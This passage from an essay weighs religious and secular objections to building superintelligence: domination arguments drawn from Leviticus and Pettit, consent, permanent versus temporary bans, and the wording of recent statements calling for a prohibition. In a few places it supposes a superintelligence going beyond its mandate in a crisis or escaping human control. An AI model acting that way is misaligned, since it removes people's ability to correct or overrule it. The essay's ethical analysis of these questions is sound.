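Another argument comes from Leviticus 25, which says that Israelites who have sold themselves because of poverty must go free in the jubilee, every fiftieth year. Verse 55 explains that the Israelites are God's servants, whom he brought out of Egypt. The rabbis of the Talmud added that they were therefore not to be servants of servants. Someone could apply this to AI and say that it would be strange to obey a machine that people had made to serve them. The chapter separately forbids treating Israelite servants harshly,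 but the reason in verse 55 applies to gentle masters too.

The verse protects only Israelites, and a few lines earlier the same chapter allows them to keep foreign slaves permanently. To apply it to everyone, a critic has to argue that God has the same claim on all people, perhaps because he made them all. Most Jews and Christians today would accept that, but the argument then relies on the creation rather than the escape from Egypt.

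In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out a difficulty for believers who borrow Pettit's argument. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody can overthrow him, so if Sparrow's argument shows that we should not want a friendly superintelligence, it also shows that we should not want God to exist. Luck thinks that people who want God to exist should give up the idea that we ought to be completely free.

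Leviticus suggests another answer, that people already have a master and may not take a second. God may rule them because they are his, and a machine would not have the same right, however good it was. Pettit's argument is different because he objects to every master. A believer who says that even a kind master makes people unfree has to say the same of God or explain why God is an exception. An old Anglican prayer treats God as an exception when it describes service to him as "perfect freedom".

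Benanti argues that human intelligence includes wisdom and moral reasoning, and that confusing these with data processing is a grave error. On this view, people who let a machine rule them would be obeying something that lacked wisdom, however often it was right. He also says that AI must remain a legal object and never become a legal subject, because rights belong only to those capable of duties. A law saying so would keep a machine from holding office, but not from ruling if nobody could switch it off.

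In paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo calls on people to "disarm" AI. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he warned when presenting the encyclical that AI could concentrate power unless ethical oversight guides it. The word "disarm" suits a domination objection, because a soldier who promises not to shoot is still armed. But the word does not obviously call for a ban, since a disarmed soldier can still do useful work.

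### Three machines

If nobody can overrule the machine, more evidence of its kindness will not satisfy Miriam. Shared ownership will not satisfy her either, because joint owners who cannot command the machine have only legal title to it. A public vote in its favour would show that people welcomed it, but slaves may welcome a kind master and still be slaves. Evidence that people could control the machine would answer her objection, but only if they could use that control in practice.

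Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate that people must regularly renew and have a constitutional right to revoke. He observes that this right means little if they cannot exercise it in practice. Roman dictators held full authority for up to six months in an emergency, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once his emergency was over. But he belonged to a society that expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Rost thinks a superintelligence might reason its way to accepting correction because it saw the value of human trust. In Pettit's terms, it would still be a master, because it could change its mind.

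If one company owns a machine it can control, evidence of that control makes the problem worse, because the better the company controls the machine, the more power it has over everyone else. The company would rule through the machine. Even if both had excellent records, other people would depend on the company's goodwill. Kolodny could object in this case too, because the company's executives are human beings and everyone else would rank below them.

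Pettit (1996) defined a dominator as able to interfere with others "with impunity and at will", and *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this definition to AI. Courts that could punish the company running the AI would remove the impunity. So the relevant evidence concerns institutions, and whether people can inspect, challenge and replace those who give the machine its orders. Shared ownership would answer the objection if it gave people that power. If it meant only that the government owned the machine, the government might dominate them instead. Pettit notes that a state strong enough to protect people from domination is probably strong enough to dominate them.

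The customers' consent would not be enough, because people who could not find work or medical care without the machine would agree to almost anything. A critic who objected only to the company should want different owners and better laws. That critic would have reason to ask for a ban only if no institution could keep the owner of a superintelligence in check.

Suppose the public owns the machine and can switch it off, and nobody is penalized for ignoring its advice. People ask it whom to marry and how to vote, and out of habit they always do as it recommends. If the machine cannot interfere with someone who ignores it, it is hard to say that it dominates them in Pettit's sense. But Benanti urges people not to "abdicate our agency", which they can do without anyone forcing them to. The leaders who signed the 2019 statement would probably object as well.

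A working off switch does not help if nobody would think of using it. Proving the machine harmless may make things worse, because people have little reason to question a machine that is always right. Shared ownership does not change the habit of deferring to the machine, and neither does consent, since the habit began with it. A critic would need evidence about the people instead, such as how often they overrule the machine and whether they could manage without it for a month. Benanti's proposed right to live free of AI might help, since those who used it would keep making their own decisions.

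Habit can also lead to a machine that nobody can overrule. Rost describes legislators who see a superintelligence do one job well and vote to give it another. In a crisis it might go beyond its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the result was good. Every step could be democratic, and by the end people might no longer know how to govern without it.

### Doctors, courts and churches

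Handing over authority cannot always be wrong. Patients follow their doctors' instructions, and Benanti himself, as a Franciscan, has vowed obedience to his superiors. In Exodus 18 Moses wears himself out judging every dispute until his father-in-law persuades him to appoint other judges. Critics therefore have to explain why handing authority to a machine is different.

Doctors mostly give advice, and patients can refuse it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the idea that knowing more entitles someone to give orders the "expert/boss fallacy." Rost finds a similar distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, but did not let the program determine the sentence. A superintelligence could likewise advise on everything without giving orders, though people might then obey it out of habit.

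Courts give orders, but other people can check them. Rost believes this works because the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Few citizens will read a 200-page judgment, but a determined reader could follow it. Checks can also make up for one another's weaknesses. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to face questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. With a superintelligence, he argues, all the checks would weaken together, because each requires somebody who can tell how well the machine is doing.

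People do not always need to understand an authority to trust it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can therefore judge it by its record, as most patients judge a surgeon. Rost considers this the most promising defence of rule by a superintelligence, but sees two problems. The machine might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it. Both problems seem serious for a machine that runs an economy, but less so for one that diagnoses illnesses, because people can count how many patients recover.

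These worries would apply equally to a human being with a vastly superior mind, but religious critics usually want a reason that applies to machines as such. Catholics obey a bishop because they believe his office comes from Christ, not because of his intelligence, so for them great intelligence gives a machine no right to obedience. Voters choose governments, however, and critics still need to explain why voters could not choose a machine.

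Benanti could answer that a machine cannot take responsibility. He says only humans have moral and legal agency, and that taking a life or depriving a person of liberty "must remain a human burden". A judge who jails an innocent person can feel remorse and has to answer for it, to God as well if believers are right. Benanti holds developers, companies and governments responsible for what AI does, so someone would still be answerable for a machine's decision to jail a person, but an engineer who worked on the machine ten years earlier has never considered that prisoner's case.

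This seems to me the best reason for treating machines differently from courts. Safety evidence does not weaken it, because it would apply even to a machine that never jailed the wrong person. However, it is a reason not to give certain jobs to any machine, even one far less capable than a superintelligence. To make it an objection to building a superintelligence, a critic would have to show that the machine would take those jobs without permission or that people could not resist handing them over.

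### Whether people could agree to it

Suppose everyone voted to let the kind machine rule. Pettit thinks a constraint reduces people's freedom even when they welcome it. A government's power is compatible with freedom when citizens share and keep control over it. Those who dislike a new law can then regard it as tough luck, and need not suspect that their rulers are hostile or indifferent to them. If citizens vote for a ruler that no later vote can remove, they lose this control. Periodic renewal, as in Rost's example, would preserve it only if the machine gave up power when people voted no.

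The Torah has a similar case. Under Exodus 21, a Hebrew servant who is due to go free after six years may stay if he says that he loves his master and doesn't want to leave, but his master must pierce his ear with an awl. In the Talmud, Yohanan ben Zakkai explains that this ear heard God say at Sinai that the Israelites were his servants, yet the man took another master. The rabbis also ruled that he must go free at the next jubilee, although Exodus says he will serve "for ever". His consent made the arrangement lawful, but it was still shameful.

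As with a vote to risk extinction, the voters would also be deciding for future generations and giving away something they held only in trust. The evangelical leaders in Christianity Today's report say that consent, even when informed, is not the only ethical standard for using personal data, and they would presumably say the same about giving up dominion. Benanti wants public consent before anyone develops superintelligence, but he does not exempt people who want a master from his rule against having one.

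Luck offers a reason to accept such a ruler. He imagines that luxury has corrupted human beings, who decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly machine that could not act against their interests would let them destroy or dominate all other sentient life, while one that could would stop them. Most people would prefer the second machine, even though it dominates human beings. Luck also notes that parents rightly have power over their children. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible while leaving a good ruler able to step in when that is right, though he is not confident that a real superintelligence would be such a ruler.

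His story shows that it can be right to stop people from committing an atrocity. It is less clear that whoever stops them should also have permanent power over everything else they do. Parents lose most of their authority when their children grow up, and much of their job is to prepare their children for that. A machine that people could never overrule would not be preparing them for independence.

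Even Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. If a plague were about to kill everyone and only a machine beyond human control could stop it, Miriam might vote for the machine, but she could still say afterwards that she had lost her freedom.

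## When an objection supports "never" and when "not yet"

People who think, like Thomas, that no creature should make a superintelligence often want a permanent ban, and people who think, like Ruth, that nobody knows how to control one often want a temporary ban. But an objection to superintelligence in itself can allow exceptions, and an objection to its risks can be permanent. Islam forbids pork in itself but lets a starving person eat it. A believer who counts extinction as an infinite loss will never accept any risk of it, even though that objection is entirely about consequences.

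A prohibition is intrinsic if it condemns the act itself, absolute if no benefit can outweigh the wrong, and permanent if it will never lapse. The rabbinic rule against eating chicken with milk has lasted many centuries, but it is not intrinsic because it is a precaution. Catholic teaching condemns adultery in itself and accepts no benefit as an excuse, yet a man who may not sleep with a married woman may do so if her husband dies and she marries him. This is because sex between them is no longer adultery, not because the teaching has changed.

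### From "wrong in itself" to "never"

Someone who thinks that building superintelligence is wrong in itself needs three further claims to conclude that nobody should ever build one:

1. Every superintelligence that anyone could build fits the description that makes building one wrong.
2. Nobody will find a good reason to revise that description.
3. No benefit, however large, outweighs the wrong.

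Most of the religious arguments do not easily support "never." The charges of pride and idolatry apply only to some builders and some machines, so they could justify permanent rules about how and why people build, but not a ban on all building. The argument that humanity must never be surpassed covers every superintelligence if "surpassed" means outperformed, but it still needs a reason why being outperformed would be wrong.

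Secular critics face the same difficulty. In June 2021 the American neuroscientist Erik Hoel published an essay calling for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, a phrase from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which humanity has destroyed its thinking machines and banned new ones. A reader discussing the essay on Hoel's site, The Intrinsic Perspective, quoted his claim that strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities, is "immoral in and of itself". Hoel called such a machine an abomination and wanted governments to treat it as they treat human-animal hybrids.

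Hoel proposed that a company should have to show that its AI is specialised, fails certain general tests and is not conscious as humans are. A superintelligence would pass the general tests, so his rule would ban it whether or not it was conscious. But if a machine is an abomination because its consciousness is strange, that reason would not apply to an unconscious machine. Hoel seems to have noticed this, since he told a reader that intelligence alone also raises strong moral problems. He would need to explain those problems before his objection covered every superintelligence.

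The second claim, that nobody will revise the description, is hard to guarantee even in a tradition that takes exceptionless rules seriously. The University of Vienna's *The Origin(s), Meaning, and Relevance of the Concept of Intrinsic Evil* quotes Aquinas calling theft, adultery and murder evil in themselves. Elsewhere he says that a person in extreme need who takes someone else's food is not stealing. He could keep an exceptionless rule against theft because he had narrowed what counts as theft.

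Catholic scholars also dispute where the idea of intrinsically evil acts came from. John Paul II said that the Church takes it from scripture, while the theologian John Dedek thought it began with Durand of Saint-Pourçain in the fourteenth century. Aquinas's passage on such acts counts against Dedek's view, because Aquinas died before Durand began writing. But the passage explains that these acts are evil because they lack "the requisite circumstances". If so, the word "theft" already includes the judgement that nothing about the situation justified taking the goods. "Building a machine that outperforms people" includes no such judgement, so a critic has to argue that nothing about the situation justifies building it.

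Joseph Selling, a theologian who criticised John Paul's encyclical, thinks the phrase "intrinsically evil" mostly confuses people because it ends the discussion before they have examined the act. That seems too harsh, since people can examine an act carefully and then conclude that it is always wrong. But superintelligence does not exist yet, and its critics are guessing about much of what its builders will do. In fifty years, "making a rival to God" may seem an apt description, or it may seem as misguided as Tertullian's complaint about dyed cloth.

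### How much would have to be at stake

Philosophers who otherwise agree are divided over the third claim, that no benefit outweighs the wrong. A moral theory is deontological if it holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, mention the traditional Catholic view that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, and contrast it with the view that such a rule may be broken when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* connects the first view, absolutism, with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

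The second view is threshold deontology. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the version defended by the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Moore holds that one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from death, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough lives. Averting horrors is more likely to justify such an act than making comfortable people more comfortable. If Thomas reasoned like Moore, the prospect of cheaper goods would not change his mind, but a plague that only a superintelligence could stop might.

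Defenders of the view usually set the threshold so high that in ordinary life the view forbids almost everything absolutism forbids. Some use a fixed threshold, and others vary it with how wrong the act is, so that stepping on a baby needs far more justification than stepping on a snail. Thomas would then have to say how wrong building a superintelligence is compared with acts like lying or killing. Religious critics rarely make that comparison.

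Threshold deontology has well-known problems. Nobody has convincingly explained why the threshold for torture should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. Alexander also pointed out that if 999 people are in danger and the threshold is a thousand, a rescuer could seemingly justify killing an innocent person to save them all by first putting one more person in danger. Similarly, a government that wanted a superintelligence could neglect other ways of fighting a disease until only the machine could save enough people, and then say that the emergency left it no choice. The sliding version may also amount to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm the agent causes.

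If Thomas does accept a threshold, safety evidence matters to him after all. Suppose a plague is about to kill one billion of the world's eight billion people, and a superintelligence would stop it but might instead kill everyone. If the chance of that is ten percent, building the machine would cause 0.8 billion deaths on average, for a net saving of 0.2 billion lives. At one percent, the net saving would be 0.92 billion. If Thomas's threshold is half a billion lives, he must refuse the first machine and may build the second. He still thinks building one is wrong in itself, but the safety evidence changes how many lives he can expect it to save.

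The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied to Hoel along these lines in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*. De Vries agreed that people should not create abominations, but thought the good AI could do outweighed this. Self-driving cars, for example, might prevent 135,000 of the 1.35 million road deaths a year. Hoel's rule would apparently allow a specialised AI that only drove cars, so people wouldn't have to give up this benefit and it doesn't count against his ban. But De Vries does accept that the wrong is real and still thinks benefits can outweigh it, and critics who say "never" have to rule that out.

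An intrinsic objector also has to decide what to do about other people who are building the machine. De Vries feared that a moratorium would leave strong AI to countries such as North Korea. A company might tell Thomas that by building one superintelligence it could prevent ten others. If building one is wrong, building ten seems worse, so it is strange for Thomas to forbid the one act that would prevent the ten. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. A common reply is that the duty is personal, so Thomas must not do the wrong himself even to prevent other people's wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the paradox may be easier to handle if morality consists of God's orders to each person individually. An order to Thomas not to build a superintelligence would not require him to minimise the number that others build.

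### Four combinations

Whether an objection is intrinsic or based on harm does not settle whether it supports a permanent ban. The early Christian writers Theophilus of Antioch, in *Ad Autolycum*, and Gregory Nazianzen, in *Oration 38*, both say that the fruit God forbade in Eden was good, but that Adam was not ready for it. *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.*, an article in the American political magazine Compact, calls for a permanent ban on advanced AI in several industries because of the harm it would do to people's livelihoods.

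| | Supports "not yet" | Supports "never" |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | It is wrong to take a good thing before one is mature enough for it (Theophilus of Antioch on Eden) | Nobody may make something that outperforms humanity (one reading of Pope Leo's words on being surpassed) |
| **Consequence-based** | Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence (Statement on Superintelligence) | Sinful people will always abuse it; nobody can verify its safety beforehand; nobody can undo a fatal mistake; it would take people's livelihoods (Compact) |

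The top left and bottom right cells are the surprising ones.

### Good, but too early

In Genesis, God forbids Adam to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and expels Adam and Eve from the garden when they eat from it. Theophilus, a bishop writing around the year 180, says that the tree was good and that death came from the disobedience, not the fruit. He says the fruit contained only knowledge, which is good for people who use it with discretion. But Adam was still an infant, he argues, and infants drink milk before they eat bread. God wanted to test Adam's obedience and to keep him simple and sincere for some time longer.

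In Genesis, Eve sees that the tree is good for food. If Theophilus is right, she judged the fruit correctly, but eating it was still wrong, and further tests of the fruit would not have changed that.

This objection passes the safe-machine test. Theophilus says it is unseemly for small children to be wise beyond their years, and that children should obey their parents. Neither reason depends on the fruit being harmful. His objection is also temporary, since children grow up. Gregory, preaching on the birth of Christ in 380 or 381, comes closer to an objection based on harm. He takes the tree to stand for contemplation, which is safe only for people with mature habits and bad for those who are still simple and greedy. He says the tree "would have been good if partaken of at the proper time". But the danger he describes lies in the person who eats, so an improved fruit would not have helped.

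Neither writer was discussing technology, so applying the story to superintelligence takes further argument. Adam had a direct command, and the God who gave it could also have told him when it no longer applied. Nobody has such a command about superintelligence, and children are poor judges of whether they have grown up. A church that said "humanity is too young for this" would have to explain who could decide when humanity is old enough. If nobody could, the ban would never end, even if its supporters had called it temporary.

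In paragraph 93 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV cites the twentieth-century theologian Romano Guardini's remark that people today have not been trained to use power well. Pope Francis had quoted the same remark in *Laudato si'*, where he complained that responsibility, values and conscience had not kept up with technology. People can learn to use power well, so the remark fits a "not yet" better than a "never". So does Leo's view that technology is not "inherently evil" but takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it, since the technology might improve if those people became wiser.

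Guardini's remark can support either kind of objection. Most readers will take it as a warning that untrained people will misuse power, which is a prediction about harm. A reader closer to Theophilus might think it unfitting for people to hold such power before they have earned it, even if by luck they never misuse it. Both readers would need evidence about people, because a perfect test result for a machine would not show that its owners had become patient, just or able to refuse a profit.

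It is hard to say what would show that humanity has matured. Hoel suggested to a reader that the success of disarmament might. He said that the number of nuclear weapons had fallen from about 30,000 at the height of the Cold War to around 1,700 usable warheads, and that no major state has a biological weapons programme. His nuclear figures match the American arsenal alone, and the world still has several times as many warheads. But if countries can give up weapons they already have, that is some evidence that people can learn to restrain themselves. Someone who thinks humanity is immature could reply that countries disarmed mostly out of fear, and that restraint based only on fear is not maturity.

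### When fear of harm supports "never"

Ruth's objection no longer holds once somebody shows her how to control the machine. Other objections based on harm are meant to last, because the facts behind them seem unlikely to change.

Christians traditionally believe that everyone is inclined to sin and that no education or government will cure this before Christ returns. A critic may argue that people will therefore always be tempted to abuse a superintelligence, and that eventually someone will. This differs from Guardini's point, because training cannot remove sin.

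The argument works only if the danger continues for a long time. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse is 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. After several centuries it is close to certain. But the risk may fall as people build better safeguards. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk can never exceed 2 percent. So the doctrine of sin does not by itself make a catastrophe certain. The critic also has to show that safeguards cannot improve fast enough.

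The doctrine that people are sinful also applies to those who run governments and keep nuclear weapons, and most Christians have concluded that governments need checks, not that nobody should govern. The critic can reply that a superintelligence would be too powerful to check. That may be true, but it is a claim about machines and institutions that engineers and lawyers could try to disprove.

Some critics believe that nobody can establish a superintelligence's safety before building it, because tests on weaker systems may not show how a much stronger one will behave. The only decisive test would be to build it, which the ban exists to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubts that anyone can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe. He still signed the Statement on Superintelligence, because he thinks people can reduce the risk to an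 acceptable level, as they do with most things.

Whether anyone can meet the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, therefore depends on how people read them. Scientists often reach consensus without proof, but the policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed the Statement, paraphrased the first condition as "until proven safe". One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that the ban would be more or less permanent. The reader has a point about public support, since people have often used technologies for years before most of the public welcomed them. Anyone who really means "not yet" would do well to say what evidence short of proof would be enough.

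A critic who says verification is impossible is also making a prediction about science. Researchers might find ways to inspect a system's aims before it had enough power to do harm, or might increase its abilities in small steps and stop if something looked wrong. The critic may expect these methods to fail, but it would be odd to claim to know today that every future method will.

If humanity waits to build a superintelligence, it can still build one later, but if it builds one that kills everyone, nobody can try again. One of Hoel's readers used this to argue for a pause of a few centuries, saying the benefits would still be there "in a hundred or a thousand years".

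Building superintelligence will be just as irreversible in a thousand years, and waiting will still leave the choice open, so this argument for a long pause may turn out to be an argument for a permanent one. Learning could end the pause. Waiting is valuable partly because people may find out something that helps them decide, and once they have learned most of what they can, further delay gains them little. People also make irreversible choices all the time, such as having children, and nobody infers that they should never make one. Irreversibility would support "never" only if the possible loss were unlimited or the risk could never become small enough.

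An article in Compact calls for a permanent ban on advanced AI, including superintelligence, to protect economic security. Ordinary safety evidence would not answer this objection, because a machine that worked perfectly would put more people out of work than one that kept breaking down. The article still supports using technology for human ends and does not reject it altogether. If people found another way to give everyone a secure living, the stated reason for making the ban permanent would no longer hold. Some readers might then find that they had also valued work for its own sake, not only for the income.

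### Protective rules

A protective rule exists to prevent harm, but people must follow it even in a case that looks harmless. A driver who runs a red light, for example, breaks the law even if they have excellent evidence that nobody is coming.

The philosopher Joseph Raz explains how a rule can do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a rule gives people a reason to obey and also excludes some of their reasons for doing something else. The empty road is a good reason to drive on, but under the rule the driver should not act on it.

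Critics call this rule-worship. If the point of the rule is to prevent harm, they ask, why obey it when disobeying would do no harm? A defender can answer that people are bad at telling which cases are harmless, especially when they have something to gain. But if people can identify cases where breaking the rule does better, the defender must either obey the rule for no reason or make exceptions. A third possibility is to teach everyone to obey the rule and hide the reason for it, so that they don't make their own exceptions. Maimonides ruled this out when he required courts to say which of their rules were precautions.

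An example with ten companies illustrates the case for a protective rule on superintelligence. Each company presents evidence that its machine is safe. Nine are right and one is wrong, but inspectors cannot tell which. If each safe machine brings a benefit of 1 and the dangerous one causes a loss of 99, letting all ten go ahead yields 9 − 99, or −90. A rule that turns them all away is better, even though nine companies can truthfully say that their machine would have hurt nobody. Another set of good results would not help the inspectors, because the tenth company has good results too.

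Evidence about the inspectors could justify repealing the rule. If a new method reliably picked out the dangerous machine, they could approve the other nine, and the reason for refusing all ten would be gone. It would also matter whether governments could allow one machine without being pressed to allow the next, which is the worry behind the rule on chicken and milk. Some of this evidence would have to come from weaker AI systems, since there would be no superintelligences to study if everyone obeyed the ban. Inspectors could predict which of those systems would misbehave in use and then check how often they were right.

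Even good evidence that a danger has passed may not lead a tradition to repeal its safeguards if it treats them as permanent, as Maimonides did with those that all Jews had adopted. People may defend this permanence by saying that a rule is easier to keep when everyone expects it to last. They then have to think that this benefit justifies keeping the rule even after the reason for it is gone.

A rule meant to protect people can also sound as though it condemns something in itself. After the revolt in *Dune*, people live under the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", which seems to condemn the likeness itself. But according to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, the revolt began because reliance on machines had allowed a class of technocrats to rule everybody else. The commandment alone doesn't settle whether a machine under democratic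 control would be acceptable, though the history at least shows why the question arises.

### Holding both objections and campaigning on one

Esther belongs to the same congregation as Ruth and Thomas and agrees with both. She runs a campaign to ban superintelligence, and because most of her neighbours are not religious, her leaflets mention only the danger. Then engineers show, to the satisfaction of nearly every scientist, that they can build it safely.

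Her position depends on how her two reasons combine. If either is enough on its own, she should still oppose the machine now that the danger is gone. But she may instead add them together and weigh them against the benefits. Say that the wrong of making such a thing counts for 3, the danger for 4, and the benefits for 5. Before the engineers' discovery, the case against building was 7 to 5, and now it is 3 to 5. She still has her religious objection, but it was never strong enough on its own to justify a ban. Many people who hold both kinds of objection have probably not asked themselves which way they combine them, because both ways lead to the same vote while the danger remains.

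Her campaign may also have committed her to something. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Read strictly, this sets two conditions that must be met before the ban ends, but it does not commit signatories to ending the ban once they are met. Esther can sign it and, even after scientists agree on safety, argue that the public should withhold the support that the second condition requires.

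Most people, though, would hear more than the strict meaning. A father who tells his daughter that she can't go out until she has finished her homework has not literally promised that she can go out afterwards, but she would be right to feel cheated if he had always meant to keep her in. Companies would have a similar complaint if they spent years meeting a safety condition because campaigners had led them to think it would settle the matter. Ruth might have one too, if she had given up her evenings to a campaign whose organiser wanted something she did not.

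Leaving a reason out of a leaflet is not usually dishonest. People who speak to a mixed public often choose reasons their audience could share, and Comstock's worry about imposing one community's beliefs on everyone gives Esther some cause to do so. She also believes the reasons in the leaflets. But she misleads people if she implies that safety is her only condition, for example by telling a legislator that her group would welcome a machine it knew to be safe. If someone asks her directly whether she would accept such a machine, she should say no or that she is not sure.

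Her private reason may also affect how she judges the evidence. Someone who will oppose the machine in any case has little to lose by finding fault with each new safety study. Esther could reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what evidence would convince her that the machine is safe, and keeping to that standard. If the evidence met it, she could say, "I no longer think it will kill us, and I still think we should not build it."

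Hoel objects to strong AI both in itself and because of its risks. When a reader wrote that even a "successfully aligned" AI would be a final departure from the human world, Hoel answered that this was "pretty much exactly" how he felt. In another reply, he said he could use his platform to help AI safety get the attention that climate change and nuclear weapons receive. His essay had already called strong AI immoral in itself, so his support for AI safety doesn't mean that a safe AI would satisfy him.

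Campaigners may also lose less by being candid than they fear. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement on Superintelligence had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", because he was worried about how research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved the machine safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent, and he may be right, since opponents of a ban would probably find a permanent one worse once it looked likely to become law.

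The philosopher Jeff McMahan similarly tells his fellow opponents of torture, in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, that they need to be "clear and convincing about the basis of our opposition". He thinks that an absolute case against torture is implausible, and that vague appeals to human dignity weaken the opposition. Esther can take his advice without accepting his view of absolutes. If she thinks that making a superintelligence is wrong in itself, her neighbours can consider her reasons only if she tells them what they are, though they may still reject them.

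## What recent religious statements commit their authors to

Since the spring of 2025, religious leaders have signed or written several short texts about advanced AI, and in some of them a single word greatly changes the commitment. A ban on superintelligence "until" scientists agree could later allow it, while a ban that says "never" would not. Signatories may not have thought hard about such words, but a company that spends years trying to meet a condition will read them closely.

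### Two conditions, three wordings

In September 2025 a group of experts addressed an appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, to Pope Leo XIV, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". They describe themselves as an independent roundtable of scholars, technology leaders and others from many nations and faiths. The appeal contains no theological argument and is a religious statement mainly because they addressed it to the pope.

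In their passage on superintelligence, they first declare that building uncontrollable systems is "morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited". They conclude from this ("Therefore") that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence "until" there is both a broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably" and clear and broad public consent.

The first rule has no end date, and the second does. The word "therefore" implies that superintelligence is forbidden because it would be an uncontrollable system, so if scientists agreed that people could control one, it would no longer break the first rule. But this does not explain the condition about consent, since the public could refuse a machine that everyone knew to be controllable. The roundtable gives no separate reason for that condition, but presumably its members think people should have a say in something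 that would change their lives so much.

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence a month later, although the press release now on its website is dated March 2026. The Statement's two conditions are almost the same as the roundtable's, but the second is "strong public buy-in" instead of consent. People can consent to something they dislike, as patients do before an operation. Buy-in suggests active support, which is harder to get. Neither text specifies which public has to agree, so a company might meet the condition in one country but not in another.

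Neither text names anyone to decide whether the conditions have been met. The roundtable calls for a binding treaty and an independent oversight institution with enforcement powers, and that institution could presumably decide. The Statement is one sentence long and leaves the matter open.

The two groups also ban slightly different things. The institute's ban covers AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The roundtable's covers "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence", and a system is agentic if it pursues goals by acting on its own. The roundtable's ban might therefore cover a system that has the potential to surpass people but has not done so, and might not cover a superintelligence that only answers questions.

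Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican, repeats much of the appeal in his article, some of it nearly word for word. Like the appeal, he calls building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable and asks for scientific consensus and public consent. But he asks for consensus that advanced AI "can be built safely and controllably", while the appeal and the Statement ask for consensus that it "will be done" safely and controllably. Scientists might agree that a careful team could build a safe machine and still expect competing companies to build a dangerous one. That would satisfy Benanti's wording but not the other two. He probably did not intend the difference, since he also signed the Statement.

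Benanti adds the theology that the roundtable left out. He writes that human intelligence is sacred and comes from the soul, the "divine spark". These beliefs have little to do with his conditions, because a scientific consensus about safety and public consent would be enough for him to let the work go ahead, even though the machine would still have no soul. His theology explains why he thinks a machine should not hold authority or have rights, but not how dangerous the machine would be. One reader of the article similarly argued that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the difference doesn't limit what machines might become able to do.

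### "Not a ban in the usual sense"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He describes it in Hardin's press release as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction.

Russell has a point. Most governments forbid companies to sell a new drug until trials have shown that it is reasonably safe, and nobody calls this a ban on medicine. But companies may develop a drug and test it on volunteers before approval, whereas the Statement prohibits development. Russell also leaves out the second condition, public support. If the public did not want superintelligence, the Statement would still forbid it, even with every safety measure he could ask for. Signatories who relied on his description would have agreed to something stricter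 than they thought.

Other signatories understand the same sentence very differently. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio talks about what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he can imagine getting there. He wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone malicious is using them. This is a stricter requirement than control, since the owner of a controllable machine could use it to hurt people. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, there could be no honest consensus that it is safe, so the Statement's prohibition, "not lifted before" such a consensus exists, would be permanent.

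A signature on the Statement shows that the signer wants a prohibition now. To find out whether they would ever want it lifted, we have to look at what else they have said.

### Johnnie Moore's two sentences

Moore, the evangelical leader, welcomes the rapid development of powerful tools for medicine and other everyday needs, but rejects "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". In his next sentence he calls superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". From that sentence alone, he would seem to object to more than the text he signed, and it would be unclear whether he would accept a safe machine. The earlier sentence suggests that his objection is to machines nobody can control.

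That first sentence comes, nearly word for word, from an open letter to President Trump that Moore and another pastor, Samuel Rodriguez, had led five months before the Statement. The Future of Life Institute hosts the letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), whose signatories include the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Some signatories are not evangelicals, including Ted Peters, the Lutheran theologian who fears that a ban would stop people from learning whether a machine can become a self.

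Peters could do so consistently, because the letter does not ask for a ban. Its signatories want "the AI revolution accelerating responsibly" and insist that America must win the AI race. They ask for an advisory council, or an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They accept that creating an intelligence that might surpass people raises "profound theological and ethical questions", but do not try to answer them.

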